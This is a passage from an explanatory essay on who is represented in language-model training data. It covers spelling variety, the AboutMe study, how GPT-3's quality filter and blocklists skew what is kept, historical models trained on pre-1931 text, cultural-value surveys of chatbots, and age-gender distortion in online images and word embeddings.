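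This seems to reflect a loss of independent reporting more than a surge of propaganda. The rounded percentages imply that controlled outlets supplied roughly 330,000 pages in 2013 and 370,000 in 2025, while independent public media fell from about 530,000 pages to about 20,000. The independent outlets may have started to keep crawlers out. Common Crawl says that publishers have been sending it legal requests to opt out, and it publishes a list of them. If so, news organisations that protect their work from AI companies are leaving fewer alternatives to the official version of events in the corpus.

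### American and British English

Spelling roughly indicates which variety of English a corpus contains. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six corpora. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the combined count. If "color" occurs 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 75 percent.

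| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (2015, self-published novels) | 87% | 75% |
| Wikipedia (2024) | 73% | 61% |
| C4 (2020, web pages) | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb (2023, web pages) | 77% | 68% |
| RedPajama (2024, mixed, sample) | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma (2024, mixed, sample) | 77% | 68% |

One scoring method compares how common phrases of two to five words are in American and British books. By that measure, 72 to 80 percent of the text in each corpus was more American than British.

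Nayeem and Rafiei compare these figures with an even split, which is a debatable standard. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain. If people in both countries wrote equally often, about 83 percent of the forms would be American, a higher share than in five of the six corpora. American English looks over-represented only if the comparison includes the many other countries where the British Empire spread British conventions, such as India, Nigeria and Australia. Spelling is also a poor guide to nationality, since a Korean exporter may well choose American English for its website.

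The American lean continues after pretraining. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76 percent of the matching forms were American, with shares ranging from 65 to 90 percent. Developers who use such data will do little to correct an American default, even if they chose it only in the sense of not thinking about it.

### Ten million self-descriptions

The most detailed study of who writes crawled pages is *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 for English pages whose addresses contained "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and found them on 10.3 million websites. They also took one random page from each site to see whose pages various filters would remove.

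The team inferred several things from each description:

- **Topic.** A program sorted the descriptions by vocabulary into 50 groups, such as law, religion or real estate.
- **Person or organisation.** An address with "about-me" suggests a person and one with "about-us" an organisation. For addresses with only "about", a classifier decided from clues such as pronouns and the number of people named.
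- **Social role.** The team labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and used them to train RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to find the roles that people claim for themselves. A sentence that merely mentions a customer doesn't make the author one.
- **Location.** Another program found place names and used the context to decide, for instance, whether "Alexandria" was in Virginia or Egypt. Each site received the country that its description mentioned most often, which was right 91 percent of the time in a check of 200 pages.

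About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Of the 2.6 million that belonged to individuals, 2 million stated at least one role, and people in the arts, media and sport were by far the largest group. Most of the sites with a known country were American or British, with India third.

The share of organisations matters for the wider argument because Bender and colleagues reason from the age and sex of the people who go online. A kitchen fitter's website mostly reflects what the firm wants to sell, so a reader could infer little about its outlook from knowing who typed it.

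Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and a program could easily guess wrong. The method also misses pages in other languages, sites without a self-description, and people who write only on other people's sites, since a forum's "about" page describes the forum rather than its users. Because people choose what to mention, *AboutMe* is a better guide to how they present themselves than to their social class. A poet who works nights in a warehouse, for example, may list only the poetry.

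### The models of good writing

Wikipedia makes up a tiny fraction of a corpus such as Olmo 3's, but it has had far more influence than its size suggests because developers have used it, along with books and popular news articles, as examples of good text when training their quality filters. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on who writes these sources.

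Wikipedia's organisers have tried and failed to close the gender gap among its editors. Few editors live in rural areas, and a small number of people write most of the content. The ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are seven American presidents, two major figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria.

Gururangan and colleagues, like Bender and colleagues before them, relied on 2016 figures for Reddit. In those figures, 43 percent of users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative, which fits Zuckerman's account of the web better than it fits the prediction of white supremacist views. The figures are now ten years old, and Reddit's users may have changed a good deal since then.

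The pages that Reddit's users linked to come mostly from a small share of sites. In OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's Reddit-based corpus, one percent of the roughly 311,000 sites supplies 75 percent of the documents, and the largest contributors are the BBC, the *Guardian* and the big American newspapers. Journalists are also unrepresentative of the public. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 percent of the American population but 17 percent of newsroom staff.

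### How GPT-3's filter worked

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how Tom Brown, Ben Mann and colleagues at OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The classifier scored each crawled page from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pages that looked more like the chosen sources.

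The score didn't decide the matter alone. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large. It kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score

OpenAI set the distribution's exponent to 9, which makes large draws very rare. In the textbook version of the distribution every draw is at least 1, so the rule would have kept everything. The software OpenAI used subtracts 1 from each draw, and the chance that the result exceeds a number x is then (1 + x)⁻⁹. Replacing x with 1 − score gives

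chance of keeping the page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page that scored 0.9 therefore had a 1.1⁻⁹ chance of being kept, or about 42 percent. The chance was 19 percent for a page that scored 0.8 and less than 3 percent for one that scored 0.5. OpenAI used a random rule instead of a fixed cut-off so that some pages unlike the chosen sources would still get in.

*The Pile* (2021) reports that its own version of the rule kept about 6 percent of pages with an exponent of 9 and 24 percent with an exponent of 3, the value chosen for the open corpus.

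### The test on school newspapers

OpenAI didn't release its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica and ran it on articles from the websites of American high school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. These newspapers have similar purposes and writers of similar ages, and the team could use each school's address to look up census figures for the area.

They then compared the average scores of 968 schools. Articles scored higher if the school was large or in a place that was urban, wealthy or well educated. Each of these differences was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score, with the other factors held constant:

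- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple story of privilege.

The filter favoured richer and more urban places, but all these factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The students' topics mattered much more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

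Small differences in score can still have large effects, because under OpenAI's rule a page's chance of being kept falls steeply as its score drops. The analysis implies a gap of 6.9 points between a school in an entirely rural county and a similar one in an entirely urban county. A page that scores 0.43 instead of 0.50, a gap of roughly that size, is about a third less likely to be kept.

Even if schools with more money produce better writing, the filter's scores did not match other measures of quality well. It scored articles from factually unreliable news outlets about as highly as those from reliable ones, and fan fiction higher than Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays. On essays from an English exam, the score depended far more on the question than on the examiners' grade, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in groups. The filter seems mostly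 to have selected for subjects and styles that are common in newspapers and encyclopedias.

Lucy and colleagues found much the same on the wider web when they ran ten filters, including a replica of GPT-3's, on the pages in *AboutMe*. A filter that discards the lowest-scoring 10 percent of all pages will discard about 10 percent of each occupation's pages if its scores don't favor any occupation. The replica would have discarded 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. If it had kept only the top 10 percent of all pages, it would have kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers'. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone discarded about 20 percent of the pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma".

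Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on the quality classifiers, but the relationship was weak. Lucy and colleagues also found that individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, since organisations can pay for editing.

Geography mattered more in the programs that check whether a page is in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. Some of these programs mistook the names of Asian people and places for another language. Other pages were discarded because they did mix languages, for example by giving the same text in Chinese and English, as a shopkeeper in Taipei might do for foreign customers. The language claim in the colonial critique usually concerns people who write in other languages, but these programs also disadvantage people in Asia who write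 in English. National wealth doesn't explain the pattern, since a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP.

### Filters that rate educational value

Newer filters often select pages for their educational value. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face filtered from its FineWeb corpus in 2024. Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, rate the educational value of several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5. Running such a large model on every page would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and kept the pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher.

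Another recent method selects web pages using the tests on which developers compare their models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking a sample of pages by their similarity to test questions, training a classifier to recognise the top 10 percent, and running it on the whole corpus. By default, the method keeps the best-scoring 10 percent of the text. The people who write the test questions therefore have some influence over which web pages are used to train the model.

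The social effects of filters that rate educational value remain an open question. Lucy and colleagues didn't include one among the ten filters they tested, and the main audit of 2026 concerns filters for harmful text. The results for GPT-3's filter may not apply. Such a filter might favour academic subjects even more strongly than GPT-3's did, and give a low score to a care worker's account of a night shift. But it might also give a higher score to a village schoolteacher's plain explanation, which GPT-3's filter could have marked down for using "you". Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the public FineWeb-Edu classifier on the pages in *AboutMe*.

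### Blocklists

Filters for harmful text look for pages to remove instead of pages to keep. The simplest is a blocklist such as C4's, which Bender and colleagues correctly expected to remove pages that gay people write for one another. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4 later in 2021 and, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), showed that such lists remove non-pornographic text by gay and other queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. Gururangan and colleagues also cite the study for the finding that these lists disproportionately exclude text by and about minorities.

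Stranisci and colleagues audited C4's list and three other filters using English pages from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. They calculated how often each filter flagged sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world.

| Filter | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 3.5% | 5.7% |
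| HateBERT, a hate speech classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Among the four filters, only C4's blocklist clearly over-flagged transgender people and women, although the paper's summary describes this as a pattern across all systems. The blocklist flagged 61.4 percent of mentions of women and 47.3 percent of mentions of men. For the other three filters, the gaps were no more than 2.5 percentage points for transgender mentions and 2 points for women. The broader pattern comes from three guardrails, Llama-Guard-3-8B, MD-Judge-v0.1 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which all flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. Guardrails are models that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs, so they can't change a corpus that developers have already used, though they can keep the chatbot from discussing what it learned.

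Even the result for C4's list is hard to interpret, because Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In an invented example, a crawl contains 1,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 1,000 that mention cisgender people, and the blocklist flags 50 of each. The other filters flag 15 transgender sentences and 53 cisgender ones that the blocklist missed. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 77 percent for transgender mentions (50 of 65) and 49 percent for cisgender mentions (50 of 103). These rates are almost exactly the published ones, although the blocklist in the example treats both groups alike.

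The published rates don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 percent. The audit must have included some other sentences or applied different thresholds at different stages. Either way, it doesn't show what share of all transgender mentions on the web the blocklist would remove.

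The regional results are weaker still. C4's list flagged 99.3 percent of Central American mentions, but fewer than 10,000 sentences mentioned any region, and the analysis included regions with as few as 50 sentences. A handful of pornographic sites repeating the same few phrases could easily produce such an extreme rate.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters had flagged, including a sentence about how a doctor examines a wart, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. But the researchers had deliberately chosen extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample contained more doubtful cases than ordinary flagged text. The students' decisions matched 85 percent of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of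 0.46). The audit gives good reason to think that filters remove some harmless text, but 88.5 percent probably overestimates the share of flagged text that is harmless.

### The case for filtering

No developer could sensibly train on everything a crawler collects. Much of it is repeated legal notices, stray program code, pornography and abuse, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge in their critique of GPT-3's filter. But an unfiltered corpus would also be biased, because it would give the most weight to whoever produces the most text, including spammers who now use language models.

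Filtering also makes models better at their main task. Brown, Mann and colleagues found that their rule improved GPT-3's predictions on several kinds of text from outside its training data. Stranisci and colleagues cite a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text, though it also lowered their scores on standard tests. Finding out whether a filter weakens or strengthens a model's stereotypes requires a separate comparison of trained models.

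Despite these benefits, filtering can be too strict. To find out how much is too much, Leo Gao prepared training sets of equal size using weaker and stronger versions of GPT-3's filtering rule in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). The weakest version discarded 41 percent of the pages. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the resulting models worse at the tasks Gao tested. A classifier's score is only a proxy for what developers want, and the more heavily they rely on it, the more useful text they discard.

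Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather keep their work out of AI training, because of copyright or because nobody asked them. A filter that discards these writers' pages does them no harm, even if other people with the same backgrounds would like to be better represented.

Some of the damage from blocklists looks avoidable. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish, with each list, how often it flags text about different groups. A developer who saw that blocking "twink" mostly removed ordinary writing by gay men could take it off the list and still catch most pornographic pages, which contain plenty of other words on the list.

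## Whether a model takes on the period and culture of its text

Developers train historical language models only on text written before a chosen date, which changes the whole corpus instead of the small part affected by taking one word off a blocklist. These models are the clearest test of whether a model takes on the outlook of its text, because a corpus with nothing written after 1913, for example, can't pass on the views of 2026.

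### Models that stop at a date

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century. The model has 7.24 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Nearly 98 percent of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

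Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens from text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books, and chose the date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. This corpus is still less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, economic historians in Zurich, built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs* explains that they didn't tell a modern chatbot to ignore everything after a certain year because no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned. Similarly, a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed. They say their models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than a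 prompted chatbot does, though the article gives no figures.

### Checking for leaks

Later text gets into these corpora easily. A library may have stamped an old book or added a modern preface. Catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of a journal that began before 1913 passed Luo and colleagues' filter. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a source of this kind.

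One test for leaks measures how improbable a model finds descriptions of events from different years:

bits per byte = −log2(probability of the description) / length in bytes

Luo and colleagues scored descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 by how improbable each was under a model, in bits per byte. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for example, scores 1.2. For the historical models, the scores began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher for events after it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, they remained flat.

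Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 of the events and had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite grade the answers. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions gave the right year and some correct information for 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of those after it. Talkie's chat version did so for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff and none after it.

The low figures for later events are only partly reassuring, because a model that can recall only one in sixteen of the events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of what had leaked. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though it scored zero on the stricter version of this test. Leaked attitudes are even harder to check for, and Luo and colleagues concede that social values from after 1913 may have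 leaked into TypewriterLM without their tests detecting it.

### How post-training brings the present back

Post-training normally relies on example answers from living people or other models, and both would teach a historical model modern habits. Levine and colleagues therefore took Talkie's first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version wrote listicles after going through this process.

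If training with a modern judge can make a model built on text from 1930 write listicles, it can presumably also make the model talk about women or Jews in a modern way. An unprejudiced answer from the chat version is therefore poor evidence of what the old text contained.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in TypewriterLM's example answers to come from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern taste still had some influence, because a modern model helped choose which answers to keep.

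Old examples can also shift a model toward an earlier part of its own period. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. In one reply, the president was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Breen thinks the manners books, one of which dates from 1859, make the chat version more Victorian than the base model. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* includes a prediction by Talkie that steamships in 2026 will take ten days between London and New York, about twice as long as the fastest liners took in 1930.

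### Empire, women and Jews

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, over a third of them parliamentary or legal. They then mapped how the model represents fifty words about civilisation and empire. "Progress" was close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a model based on BERT, a small Google model from 2018, it was close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

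This is consistent with the model having absorbed the idea that empire brought progress, but the evidence is one plot of words that the researchers picked. The plotting method, t-SNE, reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances. The two models also differ in design as well as text. A more reliable check would be to count how often "progress" and "empire" occur together in the corpus and convert the count to PMI.

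The evidence about women mostly concerns how often they appear. In TimeCapsule's corpus, "he", "him" and "his" occur five times as often as feminine pronouns. Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, profession and home. The characters they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often Londoners, with professions such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman". Neither result shows what the models would say about votes for women.

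The most careful attempt to count prejudice is *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a Polish study that trained three small base models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The largest, with 349 million parameters, thoroughly reflects that period. When prompted for the year Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one.

Kocur prompted two of the models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a common phrase of the period, when Galicia was an Austrian province. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model imitated a demographic report but invented the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. Kocur says that because the prompt names the topic, these outputs show only that the models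 can produce such text.

To find out how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur had the largest model continue 2,577 passages from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. A word list flagged 320 continuations that did mention one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced.

Three in 32 is 9 percent, but with so few readings the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. In that case, roughly 0.4 to 3 percent of all the neutral continuations would contain prejudice. Automated grading didn't narrow the range, because five modern models that judged a similar set gave rates that differed by a factor of 6.3.

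There is even less evidence on race. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Such warnings are believable, but they aren't measurements of a model's output.

### Talkie and its modern twin

A historical model and an ordinary chatbot differ in training text, size and post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. Levine and colleagues avoided this by building a second model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but trained it on modern web pages from FineWeb. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap between them.

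In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both base models with questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. They checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several alternatives, some factually wrong and others anachronistic.

| Task | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a passage | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Pick a passage that fits a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
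| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The gap must come from the text, and poor scans of old books can only have held Talkie back. But the gap reflects style as well as outlook, since a web-trained model may prefer an answer simply because it sounds modern.

Neither team reports comparing the twin models' opinions. Researchers could easily do so by having both base models complete the same sentences about empire or women's suffrage many times and counting how often each attitude appears.

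The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). In it, 240 people chatted with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then predicted whether the model would call various morally contested situations good or bad. Those who chatted with Talkie became less inclined than the others to think that people in the past were more moral. Talkie's judgments evidently seemed different enough to change minds, but the participants knew which kind of model they were using, and the two models differ in much more than the dates of their training text.

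### Archives and populations

Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that such models represent the surviving archives, which depend on who could write, what kinds of text people kept and what lasted. Poibeau separates claims about texts, about the discourse of a period and about its population, and each needs more evidence than the one before. Kocur's results can support the claim that certain Polish newspapers linked Jews with drink. They are weaker evidence that the Polish press in general did so, and they can't show what most Poles believed.

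This is a practical problem because the corpora are narrow. Almost 79 percent of Kocur's text comes from one digital library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków. About 94 percent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals, in which peasants who couldn't read are barely represented.

Even the people who published in a given period did not share a single outlook. One of Underwood and colleagues' questions is about Thomas Macaulay, the British official famous for promoting English education in India. A government report from 1882 says his advocacy was decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, says that Indians themselves had introduced Western education before Macaulay wrote his minute on it. If libraries kept more of the officials' reports than the nationalists' books, a model of the period would tend to credit Macaulay.

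Modern text has the same limitation. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) built 734 simulated characters from the scripts of films released between 1990 and 2019 and gave them survey questions about gender. The male and female characters disagreed more than real men and women did in surveys from those years.

Poibeau's caution therefore supports the critics of web text. If a historical model reproduces the views of people whose writing got into libraries, a web-trained model should reproduce the views of those whose writing got into the crawl. But historical models are an extreme case because all their text comes from the past, so they can't show which outlook a model will favour when its corpus mixes several, as web corpora do.

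### Modern models writing as the past

A user who wants a Victorian opinion could also ask a modern chatbot for one. If the answer were convincing, the age of the training text would matter much less.

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had found GPT-4o's imitation of period prose unconvincing. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to estimate when prose was written placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period's style far better, though its writing made less sense.

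Models have improved quickly. In *Chronologic*'s writing tasks, where authentic passages average 90 points, GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9. Claude Sonnet 5 did the grading, and a smaller check with six human judges showed the same general pattern. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical context for each question, its score fell from 68 to 54.3, so it was using the context and not just producing generic old-fashioned prose.

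GPT-6 Astra usually gets the decade right, but the best models still exaggerate how the past differed from the present. In model-written passages of nineteenth-century fiction, Underwood and colleagues found characters who said "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women who were too pious. These exaggerations resemble the stock details that Zuckerman's colleague got for Srinagar. Together, these results suggest that modern models can adopt many perspectives, as their defenders say, but still tend to write them as an outsider would.

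### National values and opinion polls

Researchers who study culture in language models mostly work with finished chatbots, which are trained on a mix of text from many countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an early example of what it calls GPT-3's American "accent". Asked to summarise a section of Australia's 1996 firearms law, which puts public safety above the individual's claim to own a gun, the model recast the law in terms of the American debate about gun rights.

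One summary can't establish a pattern, so researchers turned to opinion polls. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Researchers compare how likely a model is to give each answer with the percentage of people who chose it.

Two studies of now-obsolete models compared the models' survey answers with those of people in different countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) tested an early Anthropic model on 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3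 to GPT-4o, on ten survey questions. All five models' answers reflected values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models which country's people to speak for brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

The scoring needs care. Durmus and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − √[ ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ]

where P is the country's distribution of answers, Q is the model's, M is the average of the two, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose 60 percent of a country agrees with a statement. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 50 percent scores 0.91. A model that gives it 100 percent scores only 0.51, although it picked the majority's answer. Against a country where 95 percent agree, the same overconfident model scores 0.84. A model can therefore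 look close to a country partly because people there agree with one another.

Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, linked such results to the amount of text online. The digital resources available in a language accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how well GPT-4o reproduced its speakers' values, and 72 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the critics' argument, but languages with plenty of text tend to be spoken in rich countries, whose values are often closer to American ones. A model that gave American answers everywhere would also do best in those countries, whatever it had learned from their languages.

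A newer study, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm et al., 2025), casts some doubt on the link with language. It compared Google's Gemma models and several OpenAI models with survey results in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better, but the OpenAI models showed no such pattern.

Translating a question into another language is an unreliable way to get the answer its speakers would give. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers didn't necessarily become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. A base model should treat a question in Turkish as evidence that a Turkish speaker will answer it. But a model may have learned much of its Turkish from translated text, and post-training may have taught it to answer opinion questions the same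 way in every language.

The wording of a question also matters, because a model may answer one that reads like a school exam differently from one that reads like a forum post. Changing the order of the options can change the answer too if the model tends to pick the first. In tests by Trhlik and colleagues, rewording changed some choices between countries. A difference between two countries is therefore convincing only if it holds across several wordings.

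Some researchers ask the model to estimate a poll's result rather than give an opinion. This tests what the model knows about a country but provides little evidence of the views it expresses by default. *ChronoCulture* (2026) does this for different years, with models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3. One of its questions is whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The most common answer in France was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020, so a model whose French training text came mostly from around 2010 could be right about France in 2010 but wrong about it in 2020.

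## Gender and age: whether text mirrors society or distorts it

Opinion polls can show whether a model's answers resemble those of a country's people, but not whether the model describes those people accurately. Accuracy is easier to test for age than for a trait like caring. People disagree about how to measure whether women are more caring than men, but age is objective and governments publish workers' ages. If web text links women with youth, researchers can compare that link with the published figures.

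In the United States, working women and men are about the same age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no clear difference between their age distributions from 2009 onwards. Women don't cluster in occupations with younger workers either. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and the median age was −0.046, not significantly different from zero. A web that mirrored American workplaces would therefore show women and men of similar ages.

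### Nearly 1.4 million images and videos

Guilbeault and colleagues took 3,495 terms for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each term and saved the top 100 results. They also ran searches that specified gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". Three American coders judged the gender of each face and put it in one of seven age groups, such as 25 to 34 or 35 to 54. In the searches without a gender word, women were rated younger than men by 0.37 of an age group on average. In pictures from Wikipedia, the gap was 0.71. These figures can't be converted exactly into years because the groups differ in width, with most covering between 6 and 20 years.

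Coders can judge only apparent age, and make-up or a photo filter can make a face look younger. Some of the other collections in the study avoid this problem by including celebrities' birth dates and the dates of their photographs. By real age, women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia, so coders' misjudgments don't fully explain the gap. But film studios may drop actresses earlier than actors, in which case the photographs accurately reflect a skewed industry.

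To compare images of ordinary jobs with census data, the researchers matched 867 of their categories to five broad industries, the only ones for which American statistics give women's and men's ages separately. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every year of the official figures, but Google Images showed the men as older. In management, men were older, and the images exaggerated the difference.

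The study also reports that the age gap is largest in high-status, high-paying occupations. This effect is statistically significant but tiny. The gap's correlations with perceived status and median earnings were 0.08 and 0.11, so status and earnings each explain only about 1 percent of the variation in the gap.

### Age and gender as directions

Delecourt told Walsh, for a University of California article, that the team also examined language models because text has no make-up or filters. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Subtracting the position of "woman" from that of "man" gives an arrow from female to male. Subtracting "child" from "adult" gives a second arrow, from young to old.

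In an invented map with two numbers per word, the positions might be

woman = (0, 1), man = (0.8, 0.6), child = (0.6, 0.8), adult = (1, 0)

and the arrows are then

gender = man − woman = (0.8, −0.4)

age = adult − child = (0.4, −0.8)

A word's score along an arrow is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If "director" is at (0.96, 0.28), its gender score is 0.96 × 0.8 − 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.66 and its age score is 0.16, so it is on the male and older sides. "Intern", at (0.28, 0.96), scores −0.16 on gender and −0.66 on age, so it is on the female and younger sides. Because the two arrows point in similar directions, words that score high on one tend to score high on the other.

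Guilbeault and colleagues applied this idea to nine real models. They defined each end of an arrow with several words, or with 50 sentences for models that give a word different numbers in different sentences. In GPT-2 Large (2019), the gender and age scores of the 3,495 categories correlated at 0.87, so categories that scored as more male also tended to score as older. The other eight models, including GloVe, BERT and GPT-4, showed the same pattern.

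That correlation is far stronger than anything in the census, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. Many of the categories aren't jobs, and the age arrow probably measures rank as well as age. For the simpler models, the words at its older end were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" often describes a position in a company. In GPT-2 Large, the older and more male categories include "chairman of the board" and "director of research", while the younger and more female ones include "intern" and "novice". Men do hold most top jobs, so part of the correlation may accurately reflect rank rather than misrepresent age. A longer list of words, including "retired" and "aged", gave the same result, but it still contained "senior" and "elder".

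### Viewers' beliefs

The team also ran a preregistered experiment with 459 American participants to test whether pictures change what people believe. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same kind of estimate.

People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and people who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. The study also reports a gap of 5.46 years between these two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller figures.

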